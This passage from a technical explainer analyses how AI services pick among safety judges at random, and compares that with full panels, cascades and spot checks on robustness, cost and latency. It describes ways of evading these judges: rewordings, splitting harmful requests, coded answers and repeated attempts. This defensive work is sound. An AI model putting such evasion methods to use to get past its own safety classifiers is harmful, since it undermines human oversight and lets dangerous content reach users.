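If B's risk is 0.9 instead, with A's risk and *s* unchanged, the two risks differ by 0.4, which exceeds 0.3. The coin toss then has a risk of (0.5 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.55, which is worse than the 0.5 from using A alone. Drawing A nine times in ten gives 0.51, which is still worse.

The share *s* can't exceed the smaller of the two risks, because the attacker must be able to fool both judges on those requests. If B's risk is more than twice A's, mixing can't help, however different the judges are. When B's risk is below that limit, the obstacle is transfer, which moves requests from the first row of the table to the second. Dbouk and Shanbhag think it is very difficult in practice to make *s* large compared with the two risks.

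They use the theorem to explain why an earlier defence failed. Pinot and colleagues had tried a range of odds for their two image classifiers and settled on 0.9 and 0.1, but the theorem shows that these can't be the only best odds. The attacker could also fool the second classifier on every image, giving it a risk of 1, so mixing could have helped only if the first classifier's risk was above one half, and it was not. In 2022 two groups independently broke the defence with stronger attacks.

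### Even and uneven odds

In the selection game, the service did best by choosing A with probability 5/12 and B with probability 7/12. This is consistent with a theorem that allows only probabilities of 0, 1/2 and 1, because the theorem uses different payoffs.

When a service uses one judge with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*, and both give fixed verdicts, a rewording of a single request succeeds with probability 0, *p*, 1 − *p* or 1. The lines for *p* and 1 − *p* cross at *p* = 1/2, so the attacker's best choice can change only there. In the selection game, the attacker had to use one method on all requests, so the success rates were fractional, 0.3 + 0.6*p* and 0.8 − 0.6*p*. Lines with fractional rates can cross at any value of *p*. An attacker who can choose the better method for each request does at least as well, and if the judges' verdicts are fixed, the service's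 best *p* against that attacker is again 0, 1/2 or 1.

Uneven odds can also be best when changes carry a penalty, as in Pinot and colleagues' theory. For some inputs in their proof, the attacker can choose between a change that fools only the first classifier and a possibly longer one that fools both but carries a larger penalty. The attacker's net payoff is then also a fraction. Their theorem that an uneven mix can beat the first classifier therefore still holds for that game, although their experimental defence failed against attackers who could make any change within a fixed limit.

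Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for three judges with fixed verdicts, the best selection probabilities are always among ten options. The service either always runs the same judge, picks between two with equal probability, picks among all three with equal probability, or picks one judge half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time.

Using judge C half the time and judges A and B a quarter of the time each is best in the following case. On half of the requests, one rewording fools both A and B, and another fools only C. On the other half, no rewording fools C, and the attacker needs different rewordings to fool A and B. Always using C gives a risk of 0.5, and always using A or always using B gives a risk of 1. A coin toss between C and either of the others still gives a risk of 0.5. The three-judge mix lowers it to 0.375, because the attacker succeeds half the time on the first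 group of requests and a quarter of the time on the second. A service that tested its judges only in pairs with C would miss this gain.

### The most a larger panel can gain

For panels of any size, Dbouk and Shanbhag give a lower bound that depends only on the separate risks. With the judges in order from the lowest risk η₁ to the highest η_*M*, no odds can bring the risk of the mix below

the minimum over *k* of η_*k* / *k*.

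For risks of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the candidates are 0.4/1 = 0.4, 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.6/3 = 0.2. The bound is the smallest of these, 0.2, which is half the risk of the best judge alone.

A risk of 0.2 requires a very unusual panel. On 40% of requests, the attacker must be able to fool any of the three judges, but only with a different rewording for each. On another 10%, the attacker must be able to fool only the second and third judges, again with a different rewording for each, and on a further 10%, only the third. If each judge is equally likely to be chosen, the attacker succeeds a third of the time on these 60% of requests, which gives 0.2. If a single rewording fooled all three judges on just half of the first group, the lowest possible risk would rise to 0.33.

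The judges in this ideal panel share their weak requests and differ only in which rewordings fool them. Random selection doesn't help when judges are weak on different requests. If A misses 40% of requests and B misses a separate 50%, a coin toss between them has a risk of 0.45, compared with 0.4 for A alone. Running both judges on every request would stop all of these attacks, but random selection runs only one per request.

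A weak judge limits the gain because the attacker has a good chance of success whenever that judge is drawn. Dbouk and Shanbhag derive a rule of thumb from the bound that the risk of judge *m* + 1 should be at most (1 + 1/*m*) times the risk of judge *m*. The second judge may have up to twice the risk of the first, and the third up to one and a half times the risk of the second. This limit is strict for the second judge but only a guide for later ones. For example, if the first two judges miss exactly the same messages, they act as one judge, and a third with nearly twice their risk can still help.

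Their experiments include a panel of five networks that sort small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. They trained the networks with MRBoost, a method designed for networks that vote together. Under attack, the five networks had risks of 0.54, 0.55, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.67. The best mix they found used each of the first four a quarter of the time and never used the fifth, even though the fifth was within the rule of thumb. This mix had a risk of 0.51, compared with 0.54 for the best network alone. The lower bound for these five risks is 0.13, so random selection achieved less than a tenth of the improvement the bound allows.

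Equal odds can turn a small gain into a loss. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, four other networks trained with MRBoost classified 24.04% of attacked images correctly when the defender drew each network equally often. The strongest of the four scored 24.15% on its own. With the best odds the researchers could find, the mix scored 25.65%.

### The matching penny gap

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, give a condition that covers any number of classifiers and any odds of choosing each one. For each input, they take the total probability of drawing a classifier that an attacker who knew it was coming could fool, and subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that a single change to the input can fool at once. The result is the matching penny gap, named after the coin game because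 the attacker has to guess which classifier the defender will use.

They prove that

risk of the mix = average risk of its members − average matching penny gap,

where the odds set the weights in the average over members. A mix therefore beats the best single judge if and only if its average gap is larger than the amount by which the members' average risk exceeds the best judge's risk.

In the example with risks of 0.5 and 0.6, the attacker can fool either judge on the 30 requests in the first row of the table, but no single rewording fools both, so its best rewording succeeds with probability 0.5. The gap is therefore 0.5 on those requests and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.15. Subtracting that from the members' average risk of 0.55 gives 0.4, as before. Mixing helps because the average gap of 0.15 is larger than 0.05, the difference between the members' average risk and A's risk.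 For two judges at even odds, the gap is always half of *s*, and the condition reduces to Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem.

If two judges tie for the lowest risk, mixing them helps whenever the gap between them is positive. In an extreme example, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct an infinite family of linear classifiers around a single input. The attacker can fool any one of them, but no single change to the input fools two at once. Spreading the mix over the whole family therefore reduces the risk from 1, for any classifier alone, to 0.

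They also describe classifiers with parallel boundaries, which have no gap. A service would get the same result by building its panel from one guard model at several thresholds. Any message that gets past the strictest version also gets past the others, so the attacker never has to guess, and a random mix lets through at least as much as the strictest version alone. In Biggio and colleagues' spam example, alternating between a lax and a strict rule did deter the attacker, but only because the larger change needed to evade the strict rule took more effort.

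### Finding the best odds

For more than three judges, listing the candidate odds soon becomes impractical. Dbouk and Shanbhag's optimal sampling algorithm finds them by trial and correction. It needs the judges, a set of sample inputs, a definition of the allowed changes and an attack program, and it works as follows:

1. Start from any odds. Equal odds work well.
2. For each sample, run the attack program to find the change that is most likely to succeed against the current odds.
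3. For each judge, calculate the share of samples on which these changes fooled it.
4. Multiply each share by the judge's odds and add up the results. The total is the current risk. Keep the odds if this is the lowest risk so far.
5. Subtract from each judge's odds its share from step 3, multiplied by a step size that shrinks each round: *a*, then *a*/2, then *a*/3.
6. Replace the results with the nearest set of valid probabilities, and go back to step 2.

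With two judges, step 6 usually adds the same amount to both chances so that they sum to 1 again. The next table shows the algorithm running on the 100 requests from the first example, starting with a 70% chance of drawing A and *a* = 1.

| Round | Probability of A | Share that fools A | Share that fools B | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.440 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.420 |
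| 3 | 0.550 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.410 |
| 4 | 0.517 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.403 |
| 5 | 0.492 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.403 |

In the first four rounds, judge A is more likely to be chosen, so the attacker uses the rewordings that fool A on the 30 contested requests. In round 5, B becomes more likely, and the attacker switches to rewordings that fool B. The odds of choosing each judge then move back and forth around one half in smaller and smaller steps. This algorithm can set a judge's odds to exactly zero, as it did for the fifth MRBoost network, while multiplicative weights only shrinks them.

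Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that the risk approaches the best possible value on the sample, whatever the starting odds. The guarantee improves slowly. The error limit is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so halving the limit requires roughly squaring the number of rounds. For small panels, this slow improvement matters less than the quality of the attack program in step 2, because the proof assumes that the program always finds the best change.

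A weaker attack makes the mix look safer than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested this on five separately trained image networks, each chosen with equal probability. A common attack, which follows the average of the networks' losses, left an accuracy of 52.9%. ARC, from their earlier *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), moves the image towards each network's decision boundary in turn, and it left 50.7%. Changing ARC to visit the networks in random order lowered the accuracy to 49.6%. The best single network scored 46.7% under ARC, so random selection gained 2.9 percentage points against the strongest attack. Under the common attack, the gain would have appeared to be 6.2 points.

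A weak attack program can also lead to the wrong odds. If it rarely finds the changes that fool B, B looks strong and the algorithm draws it too often. For two judges with fixed verdicts, the theorem can help detect this problem. If a test finds that odds of 0.9 and 0.1 are the single best choice, it has missed some successful attacks, because a perfect attack program could not produce that result.

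ARC relies on differentiable classifiers to calculate how a tiny change to the image alters their scores. Text can't be changed by such tiny amounts, so a service would have to search by rewriting messages, and it couldn't be sure it had found the best rewrite.

### How well the theory fits safety judges

A service either blocks a request or lets it through, so the final verdict is binary even if a judge also names a category of harm. For binary verdicts, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that some fixed voting rule over the whole panel always has no higher risk than the random draw. They note that this fails with three or more labels, where the best classifier is sometimes a random one. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study that case.

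Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorems also require each judge to always give the same verdict on the same text. A trained classifier with a fixed threshold normally does, but a prompted language model may not. Suppose one message gets past A half the time and never past B, while another always gets past B and never past A. A's risk is 0.5 and B's is 1, so by the two-judge theorem the service should run only A. But if the service draws A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise, each message succeeds only a third of the time. When verdicts vary, the best odds may be uneven, the lower bound no longer holds, and a weak judge may still be useful. The service should then measure how often each message gets past each judge and return to the linear program with those rates.

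The theory also assumes a fixed set of allowed changes. For images, researchers usually limit how much each pixel can change. Dbouk and Shanbhag's results hold for any closed and bounded set of changes, and the counting argument behind them also works for a list of rewordings. Deciding what belongs on that list is hard because an attacker may translate a request, split it up or hide it in a story, as long as the answer is still useful. A longer list never lowers a judge's risk, but it can raise or lower the benefit of random selection. New rewordings that fool only B move requests from "fool only A" to the first row of the table, where the attacker has to guess, but if a new rewording fools both judges, the attacker no longer has to guess. If the attacker can eventually find a rewording that fools both judges for every request, random selection has no benefit.

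Adversarial risk is an average over a fixed mix of requests, but a real attacker can choose what to ask. In the first example, 10 of the 100 requests have a rewording that fools both judges. An attacker who will accept an answer to any of those 10 succeeds every time, whatever the odds of picking each judge. The 0.4 applies only to an attacker who wants an answer to a typical request from the sample.

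Finally, the attacker must commit to a message before the draw. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker who can't see or influence the draw. They measure the chance of success on a single attempt and don't consider attackers who keep trying. If the attacker learns the result of the draw first, they can pick a rewording that fools the chosen judge, and the matching penny gap disappears. The coin toss in the first example would then have a risk of 0.55 instead of 0.4, and the service would be safer always running A.

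## Random selection, full panels and cascades compared on cost and latency

Random selection should be compared with full panels and cascades as well as with the best single judge. A full panel runs every judge on every request, while a cascade uses a cheap judge to decide which requests a more expensive one reads. Random selection is worth using only if it stops more attacks than these alternatives for the same cost, delay and number of wrongly refused users.

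### What a full panel stops, and what it refuses by mistake

Under the any-flag rule, the full panel stops every attack that a draw from it would stop, because any judge that flags a message in the draw also belongs to the full panel. This holds for each message separately, so it doesn't depend on the selection odds or on what the attacker knows. It also holds for prompted judges whose verdicts vary, because running extra judges doesn't change the chance that the drawn ones flag the message. It assumes that all the judges read the same text and keep the same thresholds.

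In the earlier example with two judges and 100 requests, the attacker gets 50 requests past judge A alone and an average of 40 through when a coin toss picks the judge. If the service runs both judges, only 10 requests get through, because only those have a rewording that fools both.

The full panel also refuses every harmless request that a draw would refuse. Suppose each judge flags 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others. A random pair then refuses 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% of them, and the full panel of five refuses 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90%. The difference depends on how much the judges' flags overlap. If all five flag the same 1% of requests, both designs refuse 1%.

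The service could make each judge less strict. Lowering each judge's false alarm rate to about 0.40% would bring the full panel's rate back to 1.99%. But each judge would then miss some attacks it used to catch, so the proof would no longer apply, and the service would have to measure which design stops more attacks.

### Every random draw has a matching vote

The service can also reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag to block a message. A theorem by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues implies that, for binary verdicts, some fixed weighted vote over the panel has no higher adversarial risk than the random draw. In this vote, the service works out what every possible draw would have decided, adds up the selection probabilities of the draws that flag the message, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a fixed threshold.

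The proof has two steps. First, random selection is equivalent to running the whole panel and choosing the threshold at random. If the draws that would flag a message have a total probability of 0.7, a threshold chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 falls below 0.7 in 70% of cases, so the service blocks the message equally often either way. Second, the attacker's best message is the one with the lowest total probability of being flagged, whatever the threshold, so keeping the threshold secret gives no protection. The risk of random selection is therefore the average of the risks at each threshold, and at least one threshold must do as well as that average.

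When two of five judges are picked at random and either can block a message, the chance of a block depends only on how many of the five would flag it. If one judge would flag it, four of the ten possible pairs block it. If two would, seven pairs do, if three would, nine do, and if four or five would, all ten do. A random pair therefore works like a full panel that requires one flag 40% of the time, two flags 30%, three flags 20% and four flags 10%. The table uses the same independent 1% false alarm rates.

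| Flags required from the full panel | How often the random pair acts this way | Harmless requests refused | Attack that two judges flag | Attack that one judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.90% | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | 30% | 0.10% | Blocked | Passes |
| 3 | 20% | 0.001% | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 10% | Almost none | Passes | Passes |
| Random pair | | 1.99% | Passes 30% of the time | Passes 60% of the time |

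Requiring two flags stops more of the attacks that two judges flag than the random pair does, and it refuses far fewer harmless requests. But it never stops an attack that only one judge flags, which the random pair stops 40% of the time.

The theorem concerns a single score combining missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't imply that some vote is better on both. In the example with 100 requests, suppose that judges A and B each have an independent 1% false alarm rate. Choosing between them by coin toss misses 40% of attacks and refuses 1% of harmless requests. Running both and refusing a request if either judge flags it misses 10% and refuses 1.99%. Refusing only if both flag it misses 70% and refuses 0.01%. However the service weighs the two kinds of error, one of these two rules is at least as good as the coin toss. But a service with a firm limit of 1% on false alarms can't use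 the first rule, and the second misses far more attacks than the coin toss. Unless the service can adjust the judges' thresholds, the coin toss may be its best option.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe a condition under which random selection adds nothing: for any two classifiers in the set, the set also contains one that flags when either does and one that flags only when both do. The service can then build every weighted vote from members of the set, so the best single member is as good as any mix. The set containing A, B, "A or B" and "A and B" meets this condition. The ten pairs from a panel of five do not, because running the pairs AB and CD together takes four judges. Random selection may therefore still help when the service is limited to two judges per request.

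### Why other theorems favour mixing

For an attacker who can make any allowed change without a penalty, these results are consistent with the theorems in which a random mix beats every single classifier, because the two kinds of theorem compare the mix with different things. The matching penny gap measures how much a mix gains over its own members, whereas the weighted-vote theorem compares the mix with a new classifier that the defender can build by combining those members.

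A toy example from Gnecco Heredia and colleagues shows both results. The defender may use only straight lines to separate one positive point, which has probability 1/2, from three negative points, which have probability 1/6 each. No single line has a risk below 1/3, but a coin toss between two of the best lines has a risk of 1/4. By the weighted-vote theorem, at least one of two voting rules, requiring one positive verdict from this pair or requiring both, must also have a risk of 1/4 or less. That rule's boundary has a corner, so it isn't one of the straight lines available to the defender.

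Pinot and colleagues reach their result differently, by penalizing the attacker for altering inputs. The second step of the weighted-vote proof then fails, because the attacker's best message can depend on the threshold. The same was true of Biggio and colleagues' spammer, who needed more effort to evade the strict filter than the lax one.

The weighted-vote theorem also doesn't guarantee that every way of combining judges is safe. Averaging the judges' scores can raise the risk, as Dbouk and Shanbhag's example showed, so a service that replaces random selection with a vote still has to test the voting rule it chooses.

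### Fixing the random choices in advance

A service can also remove the randomness by making many random draws once, before deployment, and taking their majority vote on every request. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* that this roughly preserves robustness if there are enough draws. If each allowed rewording of a request fools the randomised classifier with a probability clearly below one half, a majority of many draws will very probably be right about any given rewording. The number of draws needed for the majority to be right about all of them grows only with the logarithm of the number of rewordings.

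In their theorem, the number of draws is

*t* = (100/η²) × log(*N*/δ),

where *N* is the number of rewordings, η is the required margin below one half, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The error of the majority vote is then at most δ plus the share of requests on which the attacker can fool the randomised classifier with probability 1/2 − η or more. For a margin of 0.25, a million rewordings and a δ of 1%, the formula calls for tens of thousands of draws. The guarantee is also loose. If the randomised classifier has an adversarial risk of 10%, the attacker could have a success rate of at least 25% on as many as 40% of requests, so the bound on the majority vote's risk can be as high as 41%.

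With a small panel, the service can run each judge once and calculate the vote exactly instead of making all those draws. For random pairs from five judges, most draws flag a message when at least two of the five judges flag it, which is the rule in the second row of the table above. Calculating the vote this way means running five judges per request instead of two.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images, using networks in which three-quarters of the first layer's filters are random. One design took a majority vote over 30 passes with fresh random filters. The other took a majority vote over 11 networks, each trained with its own set of filters fixed in advance. Under PGD, a standard step-by-step attack, the fixed design classified 63.0% of images correctly and the fresh design 62.5%. Under AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, the figures were 67.0% and 65.9%.

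The fixed networks had the advantage of training with the filters they would later use, so the gain doesn't come only from removing randomness. AutoAttack is usually the harder test, but both designs were more accurate under it than under PGD, which suggests that the attacks did not find the most damaging changes to the inputs. The experiment still shows that fixed choices can match fresh random ones when both designs use voting, although both take far more computation than a single random draw.

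### How long the user waits

This example uses five invented judges that run in parallel and need 50, 80, 120, 200 and 400 milliseconds (ms). The service can't let a harmless request through until every judge consulted has answered, so the full panel always takes 400 ms, the time its slowest judge needs. The full panel's judge time, the sum of the judges' running times, is 850 ms per request and is a rough measure of the computation used. The next table shows the results when all draws of a given size are equally likely.

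| Judges drawn | Average wait | Requests that take 400 ms | Average judge time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 ms | 20% | 170 ms |
| 2 | 252 ms | 40% | 340 ms |
| 3 | 312 ms | 60% | 510 ms |
| 4 | 360 ms | 80% | 680 ms |
| 5 | 400 ms | 100% | 850 ms |

A random pair cuts judge time by 60% but the average wait by only 37%, because one slow judge is enough to delay a request. Four requests in ten still take 400 ms, so neither the pair nor the full panel would meet a target of checking 95% of requests within 300 ms. Less judge time saves money only if the service can use the spare capacity elsewhere. The service must also keep all five judges loaded in memory, whichever pair it draws. BARRE, Dbouk and Shanbhag's training method for randomly selected image classifiers, is designed to save computation.

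If delay is the main concern, the service could simply drop the slowest judge. The other four take 200 ms on every request, less than the random pair's average, and use 450 ms of judge time. The only reason to keep the slow judge is that it catches attacks the others miss. The service could then draw it less often, by adding a limit on the average wait to the linear program for the selection odds:

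Σ *q*(*S*) *L*(*S*) ≤ *L*_max,

where *L*(*S*) is the time the slowest judge in draw *S* takes. For example, if only 10% of draws include the slow judge, and the pairs within each group are equally likely, the average wait falls from 252 to 178 ms. But an attack that only the slow judge flags then passes 90% of the time instead of 60%.

Judges that read the model's response can start checking it while the model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output judge that updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the response as soon as the score is too high. The user can read the text as it appears instead of waiting for the whole response to pass. The judge must be fast, because a slow one may flag the response after the user has read the harmful part. In a test of the system, a programming error let participants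 see up to 128 tokens after the judge had flagged the response, and one report looked at first like a successful attack on the whole system.

### Adding a random second judge

Suppose the service always runs the 50 ms judge and adds one of the other four at random. The average wait is (80 + 120 + 200 + 400)/4 = 200 ms, or 150 ms more than with the fast judge alone. To justify the delay, the second judge has to catch attacks that the fast judge misses. If an attack gets past the fast judge and *j* of the other four would flag it, the second judge catches it with probability *j*/4.

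Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, including 100 attacks that fool the fast judge. If the second judge catches 40% of those attacks, it stops 40 a day but adds about 42 hours to users' total waiting time, or roughly an hour per attack stopped. If it also flags 1% of the harmless requests that the fast judge passes, it refuses about 9,900 of them a day, or nearly 250 per attack stopped. For most services, these false alarms would be a bigger problem than the delay.

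The service should also compare this design with one that always adds the 200 ms judge. That design has the same average wait of 200 ms and the same average judge time of 250 ms, and no request takes longer than 200 ms. Choosing the second judge at random is therefore worthwhile only if it catches more attacks than always using the 200 ms judge when the attacker knows the design. It will if attackers can usually fool the fast judge and the 200 ms judge with one message but can't fool the other three with the same message.

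### A cascade in production

Random selection saves computation by skipping judges regardless of what the request contains. A cascade runs a more compute-intensive judge only when a first judge flags the request as suspicious. Anthropic has published detailed compute and robustness figures for a cascade. The original version, by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, had one judge for prompts and another for responses. It increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

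Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in that design. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and tell the model to put them together, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless without the question. The researchers therefore built a judge that reads the response together with the prompt. This judge took 50% more computation than the earlier design, so they put a smaller judge in front of it that sent it only about 10% of traffic.

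Their final system replaces the smaller judge with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers that the language model produces internally as it writes. The model has already computed these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the probe's score is high enough, a second judge built from a small Claude model scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Otherwise, the system uses only the probe's score. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second judge.

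| System | Computation relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response judges | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One judge for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a smaller first judge | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation of the single exchange judge, partly because of newer models and more efficient software. The first cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 relative to the exchange judge. The updated second judge alone accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade itself for a factor of about two. Switching to the probe then reduced computation by another factor of eight.

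Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the final system. They found one serious weakness, but no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The results don't show that the final system is more robust than the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, the expected number of weaknesses in that many attempts is 1.7, so finding one is well within chance. Using automated tools and considerable effort, expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks on the first cascade that worked across the questions.

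The cascade still saves far more than drawing two judges out of five. If a service spent the same amount on the second judge but chose exchanges at random, that judge would check only 5.5% of attacks. In the cascade, it checks every attack that the probe flags. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate judge's scores than two separate judges' scores were with each other, and that combining the probe with the separate judge worked better than using either alone. A panel for random selection also needs judges whose scores are not closely correlated.

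### Spot checks behind a cascade

In a fixed cascade, an attack that gets past the first stage never reaches the second. The service could close this gap in part by sending a random share *r* of the passed traffic to the second stage. If the second stage would catch a given attack with probability *d*, a spot check stops it with probability *rd*. For an invented second stage that catches 90% of the attacks the first stage misses, the effect on a cascade that already escalates 5.5% of traffic would be:

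| Share of passed traffic checked | Attacks stopped among those that fool the first stage | Traffic reaching the second stage | Increase in second-stage work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 6.4% | 17% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 10.2% | 86% |
| 10% | 9% | 15.0% | 172% |

Spot checks are therefore a poor way to block attacks. The service could spend the same money on lowering the first stage's threshold, so that the second stage checks all slightly suspicious traffic. This works better than spot checks if attackers find it hard to make their messages look entirely innocent. If they can push the first stage's score as low as they like, a lower threshold catches none of them, while spot checks still catch a few.

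Spot checks are better at revealing a weakness in the first stage. With a 1% check, an attack that gets past the first stage has about an even chance of being caught at least once in its first 77 uses. The service can then retrain the first stage or add the attack to the list it uses to calculate its selection odds. The checks also provide the missing feedback the service needs to learn those odds from experience. For this purpose, they can run after the user receives the answer, so they cause no delay.

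Someone has to review what the checks flag. Suppose the first stage passes 945,000 of a million daily requests, and one in 10,000 of the passed requests is an attack. If the second stage checks 1% of the passed requests, it covers 9,450 a day, including about one attack. If it flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it raises about nine false alarms a day, and a reviewer would find roughly one real attack for every 11 false alarms.

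### Comparing designs on equal budgets

A service can easily make one design look better by giving it more computation or letting it refuse more users. A fair comparison holds both constant:

1. Set limits on average judge time, on the average and longest wait, and on the false alarm rate.
2. If the full panel fits within the limits, start with it and look for the best threshold or vote. Random selection from the same judges can still win if the false alarm limit is firm and the thresholds are fixed, as the coin toss example showed.
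3. Otherwise, list the designs that do fit, including the best fixed group of judges, a cascade and a random draw with optimised odds.
4. Adjust the judges' thresholds until every design flags the same share of the same harmless requests.
5. Attack each design with a method built for it, by someone who knows the thresholds and selection odds, and choose the design with the lowest success rate for the attacker.

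With limits of 340 ms of judge time and a 1.99% false alarm rate, a random pair of the five judges from the latency example just fits. A fixed group of the 50, 80 and 200 ms judges also fits if each judge flags about 0.67% of harmless requests instead of 1%. It uses 330 ms of judge time and makes users wait 200 ms, compared with an average of 252 ms for the random pair.

Suppose the attacker can fool any three judges with one message on a share *x* of requests, and any two on the rest. Ignoring the change in thresholds, the fixed group lets through *x* of the attacks. The random pair lets through 30% of attacks when three judges can be fooled and 10% when only two can, or 0.1 + 0.2*x* overall. The two designs let through the same share when *x* is 12.5%. If *x* is 5%, the fixed group lets through 5% and the random pair 11%. If *x* is 20%, the figures are 20% and 14%. The less strict thresholds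 would weaken the fixed group, so the break-even point would be slightly lower.

The service could also use its 340 ms to run the full panel on a random 40% of requests and no judges on the rest. That would let through at least 60% of every kind of attack. The random pair lets through 60% only when an attack fools four of the five judges, so with a limited budget it is better to run a few judges on every request than all of them on some requests.

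## Repeated attempts and what an attacker can learn from them

Adversarial risk measures how often an attack succeeds on a single attempt. An attacker who is refused can usually send the request again, and if the service draws new judges each time, the second attempt has the same chance of succeeding as the first. A defence with a low average attack success rate can therefore fail against someone who needs only one success.

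### One success is enough

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table applies this to a service that draws a new random pair from five judges for every request.

| Judges that miss the attack | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | Full panel, any number of attempts |
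|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10% | 41% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 83% | 97% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | 60% | 99% | Over 99% | 0% |

If each attempt has probability *p* of getting past the randomly selected judges, the attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, or about 3.3 when *p* is 30%. Random selection therefore only makes this attacker send a few extra messages. The full panel blocks the attack every time because at least one of its judges always flags it.

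Repeated attempts can also make random selection worse than a single fixed judge. In the earlier example with 100 requests, choosing between judges A and B by coin toss worked better than using judge A alone only because the attacker had one attempt per request.

| Attempts per request | Always A | Coin toss each time | Both judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 55 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 68 | 10 |
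| 10 | 50 | 70 | 10 |

If attackers try even twice, the service is safer if it always runs A than if it chooses a judge by coin toss. With enough attempts against the coin toss, attackers can get through any request that can be reworded to fool at least one of the judges.

The formula's *p* is the chance that one particular message succeeds, so using an average over many messages can mislead. Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time on average. If every message has a 30% chance, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time. If 30% of messages always pass and the rest never do, ten attempts succeed no more often than one. Language models fall somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses tests in which researchers made many independent attempts to get multimodal models to answer each harmful prompt. The negative logarithm of the average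 success rate, which is close to the failure rate once most prompts succeed, fell as a power law in the number of attempts. It would have fallen exponentially if every prompt had the same *p*. The power law is slower because the prompts with the lowest chances tend to take the most attempts to succeed.

Even with fixed judges, an attacker's success depends partly on chance, because the language model behind them may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that one refusal does not rule out a harmful answer when a tester samples the same request again, and recommends reporting failure rates for different numbers of attempts. It leaves open whether some of the extra successes from repeated sampling are incoherent answers that the evaluator wrongly counted as harmful.

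### The case against randomness

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this weakness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. Their attacker wants at least one wrong verdict, and each attempt takes little effort and carries little risk. The attacker resubmits the same input and sees only the verdict.

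One paper compares a randomised image classifier with a version that makes its random choice once and then keeps it. If the randomised version is right about an image with probability *p*, it is right *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*. The fixed version is either always right or always wrong about an image, so more attempts don't change its accuracy. This advantage holds only on average over the possible fixed choices, although the paper presents it as a guarantee for each image. An unlucky choice can leave the fixed version permanently wrong about an image that the randomised version usually gets right.

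Lucas and colleagues' main test used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to several copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the results to calculate how often a vote would go wrong. As the number of attempts grew, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one. This happened even when each vote used 100 copies, as in the original method, although larger votes vary less from one attempt to the next.

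They also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who knows the defence and optimises the image. Randomised smoothing was about equally accurate with and without fresh noise once the vote covered five or more noisy copies of the image. A second defence, which adds noise and then cleans the image with an energy-based model, also gave nearly identical results either way. The third, DiffPure, cleans the image with a diffusion model. Under attack, it kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns in rotation, it matched the version with fresh noise.

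Lucas and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid randomness whenever possible, and should test a fixed version of any defence that uses it. The DiffPure result supports this less than the other two do, because removing all variation lowered DiffPure's accuracy by 21 percentage points. But part of that difference may come from the attack, because noise that changes makes it harder for an attack program to find the best alteration.

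The argument about repeated attempts also applies to safety judges, because it relies only on independent draws. The suggestion to fix the random choice applies less well. Knowing the noise pattern gained an attacker almost nothing in the smoothing test, but an attacker who knows that a service always runs judges A and B can look for a message that fools both. A better deterministic alternative for a panel of judges is to run the full panel or take a fixed vote over it.

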